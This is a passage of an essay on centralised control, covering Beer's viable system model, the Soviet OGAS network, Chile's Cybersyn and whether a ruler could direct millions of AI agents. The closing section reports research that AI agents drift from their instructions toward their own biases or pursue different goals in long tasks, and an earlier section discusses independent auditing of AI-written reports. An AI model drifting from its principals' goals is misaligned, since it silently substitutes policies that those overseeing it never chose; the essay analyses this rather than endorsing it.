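Farrell and Shalizi trace AI's weakness on rare cases to its training, because making a model do well on average means accepting worse results in unusual situations. An official who meets a case the rule-makers did not foresee can use it to work out what the rules are for, whereas software may apply the categories it has learned with misplaced confidence. This would be a serious fault in a ministry looking for the first sign of an outbreak.

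The comparison between AI and people is less one-sided than this suggests. Better models can improve on rare and common cases together, and a civil servant summarising 50,000 patient records would also miss most of the oddities. AI can keep the full records and reread them when somebody asks a new question. The argument therefore shows that a central AI will have blind spots, but not that they will be larger than a ministry's are now. The essay's more troublesome point is that people find it very hard to tell what a model has filtered out. Anyone can see that a form with four boxes has no room for a fifth answer, but nobody can inspect an AI's summary in the same way.

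People can also manipulate what the AI reads. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and officials have distorted the figures in response. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports instead, officials can have their staff write documents designed to impress the AI. Farrell and Shalizi do not predict which side would gain, but they expect AI to help organisations combine scattered information, such as paperwork in a Nebraska field office and statistics from Florida, which would ease part of Hayek's problem. AI could also translate between the jargons of the American armed services, which is the kind of work System 2 does. But two services may use different words because they do things differently, and a smooth translation could hide that.

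### Objections to the model

Beer's model is hard to test because any organisation that survives must have performed the five functions in some form, and an investigator can always find a weak one in an organisation that failed. A fair test would be to rate many organisations in advance and then see which survived. The hospital studies show only that people find the model useful for thinking about a particular organisation. *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* objects that Beer never explained in detail how viability and evolution are linked. A reader of Programmable Mutter who had worked with Gordon Pask, one of Beer's collaborators, complained that cybernetics was all generalities dressed up in mathematics, and that anyone who wanted to do something had to use other tools.

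Beer also uses Ashby's law loosely. Berrisford, in *Beer's ideas*, questions how well terms from the harder sciences apply in softer ones. Ashby proved an inequality about tables, whereas Beer's first "axiom of management" is an equation about organisations. It equates the variety that operating units handle among themselves with the variety passing through six channels that connect them with management, their surroundings and one another. Nobody can check the equation without first deciding what to count. The axiom works better as advice to make sure managers and their channels can cope with whatever the units send them.

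The most serious gap in Beer's model concerns goals. At the 1960 symposium, a doctor told Beer that his factory brain seemed to have "no religion", and asked whether it wanted to be good or evil. A brutal organisation can survive for a long time, so survival does not answer that question. System 5 decides what an organisation is for, but the model does not determine who should fill that role. Allende's government used Beer's ideas for socialism, Swann uses the same model in *Towards an Anarchist Cybernetics* to ask how anarchists can organise, and a secret police force could use it too.

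Another reader of Programmable Mutter discusses Auftragstaktik, the military practice of giving officers a goal and letting them choose the method. It reduces the information that must be sent up the hierarchy and adds decision-makers at lower levels, but how well it works depends on how far the officers share the goal. The reader also points out that centralising control does not remove conflicts of interest when the problem is complex. Farrell and Shalizi add that such conflicts arise at every level of a bureaucracy. A Depression-era American agency that employed people on public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No calculation could settle the choice, because the two aims had no common measure. Much of what Beer assigned to System 5 is therefore also the daily work of junior officials, and an AI that replaced them would be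 making political choices.

### When an AI-run hierarchy would be viable

Proposals to combine AI with Beer's model differ in where they place the AI. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) proposes using generative AI to help System 3 judge the quality of hundreds of pieces of research, while keeping human judgement in Systems 2 and 5. *Pathways to AGI* suggests that advanced AI may come from nested viable components rather than one giant model.

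Nested AI agents could still amount to a single controller. If every ward had its own agent, but all the agents ran on the same model, took their goals from the ministry and sent it every choice for approval, the organisation chart would look recursive but the wards would have no more freedom than before. A practical test would be to cut the link to the ministry for a week. A viable ward would have the authority, money and knowledge to go on treating its patients without waiting for instructions.

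Alarms would also need their own route, because a single AI that wrote the reports and decided which alarms mattered could filter out the same rare problem at every level. Staff and patients would need a way to reach a person with the power to act, and unanswered complaints would have to move upward automatically after a set time. The audit function would need separate checkers, such as human inspectors or a very different model, because an AI that checked its own reports would tend to repeat its own mistakes. Wards would need room to try different treatments, or System 4 would have little except the past to learn from.

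None of this would protect the wards if the ministry changed its mind. Their freedom would be secure only if something other than the ministry's restraint upheld it, such as a court or a budget that the ministry could not withdraw. But units that can manage without the centre can also defy it, so a ruler who cares most about staying in office might prefer a hierarchy that stops working without the ruler, even if it treats patients less well.

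## OGAS: the Soviet network that was never built

The Soviet Union ran its economy through the kind of hierarchy Beer warned against, with offices in Moscow setting targets for factories thousands of kilometres away. From 1959, some Soviet mathematicians proposed linking the whole economy by computer. The best-known proposal was OGAS, the National Automated System for Computation and Information Processing.

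### Planning by hand

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up each year's plan mainly with tables called material balances. The balance for coal listed its planned sources (mines, stocks and imports) beside its planned uses, such as power stations, steelworks and households. Gosplan sent provisional targets down through the ministries, factories sent back lists of the materials they needed, and the planners tried to make the two sides of every table agree.

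If users asked for 106 million tonnes of coal and suppliers could provide only 100 million, Gosplan could raise the mines' target. But that set off rounds of extra demand, like those in Cockshott and Cottrell's example, and upset the tables for several other goods. Planners with mechanical calculators rarely had time to trace these effects far, so they often ordered the steelworks to use less coal per tonne of steel instead.

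Gosplan balanced only about 2,000 of the country's roughly twelve million products, mostly as broad groups, and left tens of thousands more to the state supply committee and the ministries. Kantorovich thought tables that lumped products together this way were too crude. If the plan counted steel tubes in tonnes, a mill could meet its target most easily by making thick ones.

Factory directors also had good reasons to hide what their factories could do. A director earned a bonus for meeting the target, and planners usually set the next target a little above the last result. For example, a factory that could make 120 tonnes might have a target of 100, with each new target set 3% above the previous year's output. If the director made 120 tonnes in the first year, he would earn one bonus and then face a target of 123.6 tonnes, which he could not meet. If he only just met each target, he would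 earn a bonus for seven years before the target passed 120. Directors also asked for more materials than they needed, because deliveries were unreliable and they expected planners to cut every request.

When a factory missed its target, its managers could add imaginary output to their reports, a practice common enough to have its own name, *pripiski*. Officials in their ministry had little wish to expose it, because the ministry's results were the sum of its factories' results. In a notorious case of the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

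By 1960 about three million officials worked in planning, according to New East Digital Archive. Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who designed OGAS, estimated in 1962 that unless methods changed, the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980. Growth on that scale from three million officials would have required close to the country's entire workforce.

### Kitov's proposal

Before OGAS, in the autumn of 1959, Colonel Anatoly Kitov, who ran the Defence Ministry's computing centre, proposed a single network of military computer centres that would serve both the armed forces and the economy. Planners could have used the centres' spare capacity in peacetime, according to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Kitov appears to have been the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use, according to the historian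 Benjamin Peters's abstract in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*.

Kitov's report also sharply criticised the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers, and a commission of that ministry reviewed the report. He lost his job and his Communist Party membership. Gerovitch says the military did not want civilian work on its machines. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, adds that senior officials expected to lose power in the reorganisation.

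### Glushkov's plan

Much of the detailed story of OGAS comes from memories that Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, dictated to his daughter in January 1982, a few weeks before he died. Boris Malinovsky, a colleague at the institute, later published them. The account is first-hand, but Glushkov was disappointed and was recalling events up to twenty years old.

In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to start work on a computerised control system for the economy. Glushkov spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, watched Gosplan make decisions, and visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963. Some economists wanted a few large computer centres where officials would bring calculations and collect the answers, but Glushkov wanted a network that let officials consult any record from any point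 after an automatic identity check.

His first draft had about a hundred main centres in the large industrial cities, linked by lines fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok straight onto one in Moscow. Below them would be 20,000 smaller centres in large enterprises, ministries and towns, and above them a single centre in Moscow. Any terminal would be able to communicate with any other, so factories could have used the network to deal with each other as well as to report upwards. The plan later grew to 200 regional centres, 2,500 for branches of industry and 22,000 others, according to *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a report the CIA commissioned from an outside contractor.

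Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace money. Enterprises already paid one another by transfer through the State Bank, so the bigger change would have been for households, whose cash purchases, including black-market ones, left no record. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, advised him to leave this out because it would only cause controversy. Glushkov sent the idea separately to the party's Central Committee, which discussed it several times but never decided.

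Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, and told Kosygin that it would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He expected the first five years to cost 5 billion roubles and earn back more than that, and the whole project to return at least 100 billion. Some later accounts give 100 billion as the cost, but his memoir gives it as the return.

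### Eight years of reviews

The government commission that reviewed the plan removed the entire economic part and kept only the network. Officials burned the economic part because it was secret, and Glushkov's institute could not keep a copy. Vasily Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, objected that Lenin had founded his organisation and that it was coping well. In November 1964 the government gave him the project to rework.

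Starovsky's staff studied how many documents passed through their offices in two remote places, Archangelsk and Nukus, and worked out how fast a computer needed to be to do the existing paperwork. Another commission rejected the result, and the government passed the job to Gosplan in 1966. Gosplan drafted a decree rather than a design. Under the decree, each ministry would build its own system, on the theory that these would merge later.

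Meanwhile Kosygin, now prime minister, had found a cheaper remedy. In 1965 he began a reform that judged enterprises more by sales and profit and gave them slightly more freedom. Glushkov recalled bitterly that economists had told Kosygin the reform would cost no more than the paper the decree was printed on.

The leadership returned to the plan at the end of the 1960s, after hearing that the Americans were building ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Glushkov now asked for a new state committee to run the project, with the power to overrule the ministries, because he thought the project would fail without that authority. Every member of the preparatory commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

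The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, met on 1 October 1970 to decide on OGAS, according to a passage by Peters reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016). Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was in Baku, and Kosygin was at the funeral of Egypt's president. By Glushkov's account, Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before thinking about a system for the whole state.

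The Politburo adopted a counterproposal that reduced the new committee to a department of an existing one and dropped the economic models, leaving a plan for computer centres. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted that this might be a mistake. Peters concludes in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the leaders had "neither fully rejected nor approved" OGAS (quoted in Yee's 2017 review of the book).

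The 24th Party Congress of 1971 was just as ambiguous. According to the CIA report, it approved the OGAS concept, and the name did appear in the proceedings. But in practice the congress endorsed only additional local management systems and did not provide the money or authority to connect them. Glushkov lobbied for the rest of his life to keep the word OGAS in party documents.

### What the state built instead

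The Soviet Union kept spending on computers, and the CIA report projected a total of 24.5 billion roubles between 1966 and 1985. This was more than Glushkov had asked for, although his project would very probably have gone over budget too. By the end of 1985, 3,672 of about 44,000 industrial enterprises had a computerised management system. Most of these systems did little more than accounting, and few had a direct connection to a ministry or regional network. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, Peters describes OGAS in the 1980s as splintered into unconnected factory systems.

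Gerovitch (2015) writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* that ministries ran their industries like "separate fiefdoms" and built systems that could not work together. A factory needed more than sixty signatures to make even a plain flat iron. He also reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A 200-fold rise is hard to believe, and the two counts may have used different definitions, but other evidence also suggests that computers mostly automated existing paperwork.

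### Why it failed

Poor Soviet hardware explains the project's delays in the 1960s much better than the decisions of the 1970s. In January 1970 the country had about 5,500 computers, against 62,500 in the United States, and Glushkov's plan needed more than 20,000 centres. Gerovitch's essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) reports that the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in 1963 to design a national planning system, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network linked two machines. Bad telephone lines remained a real handicap, but if hardware had been the main obstacle, the project should have revived as computers became common. By 1976 the country had more than 25,000 computers, and the network was no closer to being built.

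Another explanation is rivalry between government bodies, especially the finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration. In the usual account, Garbuzov feared that a network attached to the statisticians would strengthen them at his ministry's expense. If so, officials should have fought more about who ran the network than about whether it could work. This fits the record well, since the Politburo kept the computers and cut the committee. According to Glushkov, Garbuzov had also privately warned Kosygin that the party would use the committee to check up on Kosygin's government. If that is true, Kosygin's absence in October 1970 probably made little difference. But Starovsky had also fought the plan, so several bodies, rather than just two rivals, were each blocking a system they would not control.

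Ministries and managers broadly welcomed computers that they controlled and resisted links that let others look in, as we would expect if they were also protecting their information. Glushkov obtained a decree for 600 standard systems across nine defence ministries, but most of the ministries kept their own designs. The military, which was building its own network, refused to share it with the institute's economists, telling them, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The CIA report says that computers threatened managers' ability to "control and manipulate information", and that in the early 1980s enterprises were adding about 520 systems a year to control machinery and industrial processes, but only 180 for management. A system that runs a furnace doesn't show Moscow how much steel the factory could make. Such systems are also easier to build and bring benefits sooner, so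 the difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that managers were protecting information.

Followers of Mises and Hayek would say that the task was impossible whoever ran it. They would expect a finished network to have disappointed its owners, but nobody finished one to test this. The partial systems did fill up with false figures, and the economist Kenneth Arrow, who sat on an American panel that assessed Soviet cybernetics in 1963, said nobody had worked out how to use the "enormous pile of material" the Soviets were already collecting. But those systems served the existing bureaucracy, which Glushkov had wanted to change. The impossibility argument also doesn't explain why officials refused the plan, since none of those in Glushkov's account opposed it on those grounds.

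Peters attributes the failure of OGAS mainly to competition between institutions. According to MIT Press Bookstore's *How Not to Network a Nation Lib/E*, he reverses the usual Cold War picture by tracing ARPANET to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration. ARPANET also had the much smaller aim of letting research groups share computers. Hutchings, in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, notes that the book does not treat the Soviet failure as inevitable. A leader who cared more about the project might have forced it through, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

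Because nobody built OGAS, its history cannot show whether a computerised centre would have succeeded or failed. Glushkov correctly warned the Politburo that the economy would be in serious trouble by the late 1970s, but his forecast is little evidence that his network would have solved the problem. The network would have carried padded reports faster unless the plan also changed the bonuses that made padding worthwhile.

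The OGAS case shows that a central state can be too divided to centralise its own information. The Politburo could formally overrule any ministry, but it depended on the ministries to tell it what was feasible, review each proposal and carry out its decisions, so any ministry that stood to lose had several chances to delay.

### Whether AI changes this

AI would remove some of the obstacles Glushkov faced. He needed dozens of ministries to adopt common formats, but software can now interpret records kept in incompatible ones. He also needed 20 billion roubles, which gave a finance minister the chance to object. A small office with access to existing files could start today for far less, and might have results before opponents could organise.

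A centre could also rely less on its subordinates' reports by comparing claimed cotton harvests with satellite pictures of the fields, or a factory's claimed output with its electricity use. Managers could still cheat, for example by running idle machines, but that costs more than falsifying a report.

AI would make the question of who runs the system more important without settling it. An office whose software read every ministry's files would know more about each ministry than its minister did, so ministers would have even stronger reasons than Garbuzov had to withhold their files. A ruler whom officials feared might overcome their resistance, but a committee of rivals like the Politburo of 1970 might not. If each ministry buys its own AI and decides what the others may see, the state could again spend more than a common system would have cost and still be unable to read its own records.

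## Cybersyn: Chile's control network of 1971–73

About a year after the Politburo cut back Glushkov's plan, engineers in Chile began work on a much smaller network for state industry. Within another year it was carrying messages the length of the country. Most of the detailed evidence about it comes from the historian Eden Medina, who interviewed many of the people involved. Her account appears in the article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), published in Spanish as *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), and in the book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

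### More factories than the state could manage

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970, promising to reach socialism by legal and peaceful means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the big mining companies and 68 other large firms. Fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's original list. Workers would strike and demand that the state step in, as they did at the Yarur textile mill on the eve of May Day 1971.

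The government sent an administrator, known as an interventor, to run each firm. The parties in Allende's coalition divided these jobs equally among themselves, whether or not they had enough qualified people. Some interventors were competent, others were not, and a few were corrupt. Workers sometimes refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of these firms. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. According to KoozArch's *How to Manage a National Economy*, Flores wanted to raise production and increase the state's control over its growing share of the economy. Beer arrived that November and designed a system around his viable system model. When he explained it to Allende, the president insisted that it be decentralised, involve workers and avoid bureaucracy.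 Beer had reserved System 5, the top level, for Allende. By Beer's account, Allende leaned back when they reached this level and said that here, at last, was "el pueblo", the people.

Flores needed none of the approvals that held up OGAS, so he could hire friends and start. He controlled a large part of CORFO's budget, and the project cost very little compared with the rest of the agency's spending, even with Beer charging 500 dollars a day.

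### What the team built

The project, which the team named Cybersyn (from "cybernetics" and "synergy"), had four parts. The most useful was Cybernet, a network of telex machines, which type out messages sent from other machines over telephone lines, satellites or microwave links. Beer could get time on only one of the government's four mainframe computers, so he proposed connecting the factories to it by telex. *Project Cybersyn*, a short version of Medina's book, reports that the state telecommunications company already had 400 machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. The offer of a free telex also helped win over factory managers, and some owners of private factories asked to join to get one.

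The second part, Cyberstride, was the software that checked the factories' figures. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version in London, which produced its first results in March 1972, while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. Results took more than 48 hours on the first computer because so many people were using it, so the team moved to one with fewer users. According to the blogger magis in *Project Cybersyn*, nobody ever connected the telex network to the software, and staff copied the figures across by hand.

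The simulator, CHECO, was supposed to let officials try out a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it. A team in England did most of the work, and Chilean engineers checked the calculations. Tests on past national statistics gave unexpected results, which Beer's team blamed on the delay in collecting the statistics. The team concluded that Chile needed faster data. A flawed model could also have produced those results, but CHECO never got past the experimental stage, so nobody found out which explanation was right.

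The operations room is the part of Cybersyn most people have seen, because its photographs look like a film set. Seven chairs faced inwards, surrounded by screens for showing factory data. Beer assumed the men in the chairs would not know how to type, so the designers gave them large buttons to press with their palms. He hoped workers' committees would use the room one day. The team finished a prototype with very limited functions in Santiago at the end of 1972, and Allende visited it, but the government never put it to use.

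Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project a "masterful branding effort" and says that a small, ambitious faction used the factory strikes to push Cybersyn into the government's economic programme. This description of the operations room is hard to dispute, but it is unfair to the telex network, which the government used every day.

### From an empty workbench to an alert

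Before a factory could join the network, engineers visited it, talked to workers and managers, and drew a flow chart of production. They chose about five key figures, such as energy or raw materials used, and worked out a normal range for each. One of Beer's measures was the share of employees absent on a given day, which he treated as a sign of "social unease".

Suppose a textile mill has 800 workers, of whom 40 to 60 are usually absent, and on Monday 100 are absent. The mill telexes its figures to Santiago that afternoon. If absenteeism were within its usual range of 5% to 7.5%, the Cyberstride software would discard the figure, and no manager would have to read it. At 12.5%, the software has to classify the change as a one-off, a jump to a new level, a steady rise or an accelerating one.

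Cyberstride used Bayesian forecasting, which gives each explanation a probability and revises it as new figures arrive. In a simplified example with two explanations, the software puts 90% on a one-off and 10% on a lasting jump after Monday's figure. On Tuesday 98 people are missing. If a figure that high has a 2% chance after a one-off and a 40% chance after a lasting jump, the probability of a lasting jump rises to 69%. A third such figure on Wednesday would raise it to 98%. The software can therefore ignore one bad Monday and still detect a lasting problem by Wednesday.

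An alert would then go to the mill's interventor, who had a fixed time to deal with the problem in whatever way seemed best. Engineers were to choose this period for each plant, and Beer thought of the choice as designing freedom, because a longer period gave a factory more independence. But too long a period could harm other factories. If a dozen clothing factories rely on the mill and hold five days' stock of cloth, a two-week period could stop all of them before anyone above the mill heard about the trouble. Once the time ran out, the news would pass to CORFO's committee for the textile industry, then to CORFO's general management, and finally to its most senior officials in the operations room.

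In practice the factory did not hear of a problem before CORFO did. Telexes in the project's archive, which Medina describes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, show that when a figure fell outside its range, the computer agency alerted the firm, CORFO's telex room and Raúl Espejo, a leading member of the team at CORFO, at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, instead recalled that his office sent the results to CORFO without telling the interventors.

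### The October strike

In October 1972 truck owners across Chile stopped work to resist the creation of a state transport company. According to an article in the collection *Chile*, the stoppage began among small truckers in the remote southern province of Aisén, and Allende's opponents called it "the national strike" while his supporters called it "the employers' lockout". Shopkeepers, bank employees, professional associations and some students and farmers joined the truckers, and many hoped to bring the government down.

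Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace with about 35 people, including the president, ministers, party leaders and trade unionists. Other centres dealt with transport, industry, energy, banking, farming, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines and a secret telephone network of 84 numbers connected them. Cybersyn's telex room at CORFO, where twenty machines ran at once, became the centre for industry. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

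People could send and act on these messages without a model of the economy. An interventor running out of fuel telexed his industry's committee, whose staff passed the request to firms that had some to spare. Another knew his raw materials were in Valparaíso and needed only a truck to fetch them. Drivers and officials reported which roads the strikers had blocked. Gustavo Silva, who ran energy matters at CORFO, valued the telex because, unlike a telephone call, it left a written record that people could check when something went wrong.

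Medina's article cites an interview in which Silva said that Cybersyn's network made it possible to coordinate 200 trucks against the effects of the truckers' strike. Many accounts make the stronger claim that it let about 200 loyal trucks do the work of 40,000 striking drivers. Forty thousand is also the number of members Medina gives for the truckers' association, which may not be the number on strike at any one time. Silva was well placed to know what the network did, but he was recalling events of thirty years earlier in which his own side had done well. Two hundred trucks are half of one percent of 40,000, and better routing could not make one truck do the work of two hundred. If the country kept going, something else must have absorbed most of the strike's effects.

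The shock to industry was smaller than one would expect from the number of strikers. Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, finds that the strike cut industrial output by about 9%. Factories presumably had stocks to draw on, and workers improvised. They adapted machines to new tasks, guarded their plants against paramilitary attacks and set up networks to deliver goods straight to households. Some seized private firms that had closed.

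Edwards also tried to measure how much the government's coordination helped. He took monthly figures for twenty sectors and used an economic model to predict how much each should have lost when the trucks stopped. The four sectors the government had prioritized did better than predicted, by 17 index points on average. To see whether this could be luck, he assigned the priority label to sectors at random. About one random choice in ten produced as large an advantage over the other sectors, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence that coordination helped.

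The benefit was concentrated in state-owned sectors with simple supply chains and military help with distribution. Food and drink, where coordination mattered most, got no measurable protection from being a priority. Under Ashby's law, a small command centre would be expected to struggle with food, because it comes from many farms and has to reach a great many shops. But sectors whose goods were delivered by soldiers would probably have done well without the telex network, and the study cannot easily separate the network's effect from that of military help.

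The government survived the strike, but Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet. Flores became economy minister, largely because of what the network had done.

### The last year

After the strike, CORFO used the telex reports to write a daily summary of production, transport and bottlenecks, which a messenger took to the presidential palace. Its data were a few days old, so it fell well short of the real-time control that Beer's early reports had described, but the government's previous statistics had taken six months. Allende told the country that by May 1973 the system included 26.7% of nationalised industries, or more than a hundred.

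Even after some factories joined Cybersyn, the team had to keep reminding their managers to send daily figures, and neither Espejo nor Benadof had the authority to force a factory to use the system. Many managers were not convinced that it deserved their full cooperation. Soviet managers had resisted letting others see their figures, and Chilean managers may have done the same, but indifference would explain the delays just as well.

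Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores came to think that no technology could deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, the loss of foreign credit, hoarding or the threat of violence. American pressure was making several of these problems worse. Beer, however, wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption.

A second truckers' strike in August 1973 supported Flores's view. The network again helped the government find trucks and open roads, but it couldn't stop people attacking the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, and by the middle of the month twenty people had died. On 8 September Allende asked for the operations room to be moved into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces bombed the palace and took power. Allende died that day, and the project ended with his government.

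### Who would have been in control?

Cybersyn became public at the start of 1973, and critics in Britain, the United States and Chile attacked it. Some thought it would not work, including the American computer expert Herb Grosch, who wrote that nobody could build such a thing in so short a time in Chile's "strange and primitive hardware and software environment". Others feared how it would be used. The Chilean opposition called it a new form of government surveillance, and the journalist Joseph Hanlon saw a tool for central control. Beer complained to Espejo that while the British and Americans accused him, Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive governments, were inviting him to build them a similar system.

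Beer replied that by control he meant a system's ability to regulate itself. He said the choice between centralisation and freedom was a false one, and that one could calculate how much freedom a factory could have without endangering the whole. He also wanted workers to control the system and design the models of their own factories, since there is "no-one better qualified to model a plant" than someone who has spent a lifetime working in it.

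His Chilean colleagues were not entirely persuaded. When Beer sent them the draft of a lecture on the project, Espejo warned that a science of control that ignored power "might be used for social repression". Beer answered, "I cannot write the next book in this one lecture." Allende had asked Beer for a decentralised system, but he had also told the French writer Régis Debray that his government favoured a centralised economy in which firms would follow the state's production plans.

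Medina is sympathetic to Beer and thinks his critics partly misunderstood him, but her evidence about how people used the system supports the critics more than it supports him. Engineers, not workers, built the factory models, using time analysis, a method managers had developed to get more out of workers. Training for workers' committees had barely begun. Choosing workers to run the system might not have helped either, because studies of worker participation have found that representatives often grow apart from the people they speak for and become a new group of administrators.

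Factories' freedom was protected mostly by habits and agreements, such as giving a factory time to solve a problem before telling CORFO. Medina concludes that without these arrangements, the same technology could have served many kinds of government, including a totalitarian one. The simultaneous alerts show how easily these protections were lost. Someone at the computer agency only had to send a message to three places instead of one, with no need to rewrite the software or order a crackdown, and a government facing shortages and strikes had every reason to want this.

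Cybersyn gave CORFO too little control to be an instrument of tyranny. CORFO could see that absenteeism at a mill had doubled, but not who was absent, and it could do little about it. A manager who disliked the system could withhold the figures.

### How much variety it handled

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* values Cybersyn as a design in which factories report, software passes up only the exceptions and people make the decisions. It does not treat Cybersyn as proof that a centre can optimise an economy. This reading of the design is right, but the rule of passing up only what a factory could not solve failed in use, so the project did not test it.

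The indicators also carried very little information. A hundred firms sending five figures each, with a hundred possible values per figure, produce about 3,300 bits a day, less than half of what the imaginary bread ministry received from its shops. Private firms, farms and most state firms were outside the system. During the strike, if each of the 2,000 daily messages had 100 letters and carried 2 bits a letter, as Ashby's signallers did, the network handled about 400,000 bits a day. It could carry this much because an interventor could type whatever mattered, such as a truck in Valparaíso, without waiting for an engineer to define a variable for it. People had to read every message, which a small staff can manage for a month and for one overriding goal, but software could now read them all every day.

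The strike fits Beer's theory fairly well. Most of the useful knowledge came from people on the spot, who knew what they lacked and often where to find it, while the centre matched requests with offers. The strike is weaker evidence against Hayek than it may look, because everybody on the government's side agreed on the goal of keeping essential goods moving for a few weeks. Deciding what Chilean factories should make in a normal year would have raised the questions about priorities that the emergency had settled.

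By 1973, more information would not have helped with many of Chile's problems. The government knew that it was short of spare parts, foreign currency and trucks, and that people were attacking the trucks it had. Like Ashby's helmsman with a stuck rudder, it could see the problem but had too few ways to respond. A military coup ended the project, and factory data such as absentee rates would not have given warning of it.

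## Can one ruler direct millions of AI agents?

By 1973 Allende's government lacked ways to respond to events more than it lacked information about them. AI agents could supply both, so a ruler with millions of them might hope to set a goal and leave the rest to the software.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby applied the law of requisite variety to Hitler, a dictator with only human helpers. He argued that Hitler's power as a regulator amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that his control over Germany had been total. Ashby added that the future would have to test this claim, and that its main virtue for the moment was that it was exact.

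Suppose a dictator of 50 million people can, like Ashby's general, issue 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. That is about 0.007 bits a day for each person, or one yes-or-no order per person every twenty weeks. Everything else the state does to people in that time depends on officials, soldiers and police acting on orders far too general to decide each case.

### Setting a goal and meeting it

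Ashby's next point makes the dictator's position look much stronger. He adds a controller, C, to the table game. C names the letter it wants, and R has to play the column that produces it. R must still see every move D makes, but C doesn't need to see any. If R is a perfect regulator, C can ask for the sequence *a*, *b*, *a*, *c*, *c*, *a* and get exactly that, whatever D does. Ashby concludes that perfect regulation by R makes complete control by C possible.

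C only has to name one of three letters, which takes 1.58 bits whether the table has three rows or three million. Ashby's two claims are consistent, because Hitler's one man-power measures what he could do as a regulator, while a dictator with perfect regulators would only have to be a controller. No dictator has had perfect officials, since people misunderstand orders and tell their superiors what they want to hear, but AI agents might come closer.

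A ruler could draw on other sources to get far more regulation than he supplies himself, as the owner of a water-bath does by using a thermostat. Ashby calls this amplification in his last chapter, and his basic example is a boy who can lift big weights because his father does the lifting.

In another of Ashby's examples, changes in the mains voltage threaten a piece of equipment hundreds of times a second, too fast for its owner to correct by hand. The owner buys a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television and a frequency changer. At a hundred corrections a second, that one choice among three leads to about three billion corrections a year. Similarly, twenty men cannot adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they may be able to maintain air conditioners that do. A doctor who keeps the men healthy could also claim to be a regulator, at a third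 level.

A ruler at the top of a long chain of agents might be in the position of the doctor, who cannot make any one of the 2,000 rooms warmer even though they all depend on him. The owner of the equipment also depended on others, because he could choose a stabiliser only after a manufacturer had designed and listed it.

A few bits can still pick out a goal very precisely. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 he estimates are in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. Repeatedly dividing the universe in half and asking which half contains the atom would find it in just over four minutes, at one question a second. A ruler with 360,000 bits a day could therefore describe a goal in great detail, if someone had arranged the possible goals so that each answer ruled out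 half of them. Whoever arranged them would also decide which differences between goals the ruler could express.

### Where the rest of each decision comes from

Suppose AI agents decide one case a day for each of the 50 million people, such as how much a family should receive in benefits, and each case has sixteen possible answers. That is 4 bits a case and 200 million bits a day, more than 500 times what the ruler can dictate. This gap does not by itself reduce the ruler's control, because most of the missing bits can come from the facts of each case. Similarly, a thermostat uses the water's temperature to decide when to heat it, and the owner who chose the setting loses no control. If the ruler's goal and the family's circumstances leave only one right answer, an agent that finds it is doing what the ruler wants.

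But if the goal and the facts only narrow the sixteen answers to two, the agents have to choose between those two on some other basis. That is one bit per person, or 50 million bits a day, about 140 times as many as the ruler's orders contain. If the agents chose at random, nobody would gain power from these choices. In practice, a model's choices depend on its training data, its developers and the staff who set it up for the ministry, so part of the ruler's power passes to them. If the model slightly favours older applicants, for example, it will do so in millions of cases, which amounts to a policy that the ruler never chose and may never hear about.

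Instructions can push a model towards the ruler's preferences, but the effect may not last. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, cite earlier research in which agents told to argue for one point of view drifted back towards the model's own biases. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, describes a similar fault in long tasks, where accumulating text dilutes the original instructions and the agent ends up pursuing a different goal.

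### Goals that do not settle the case

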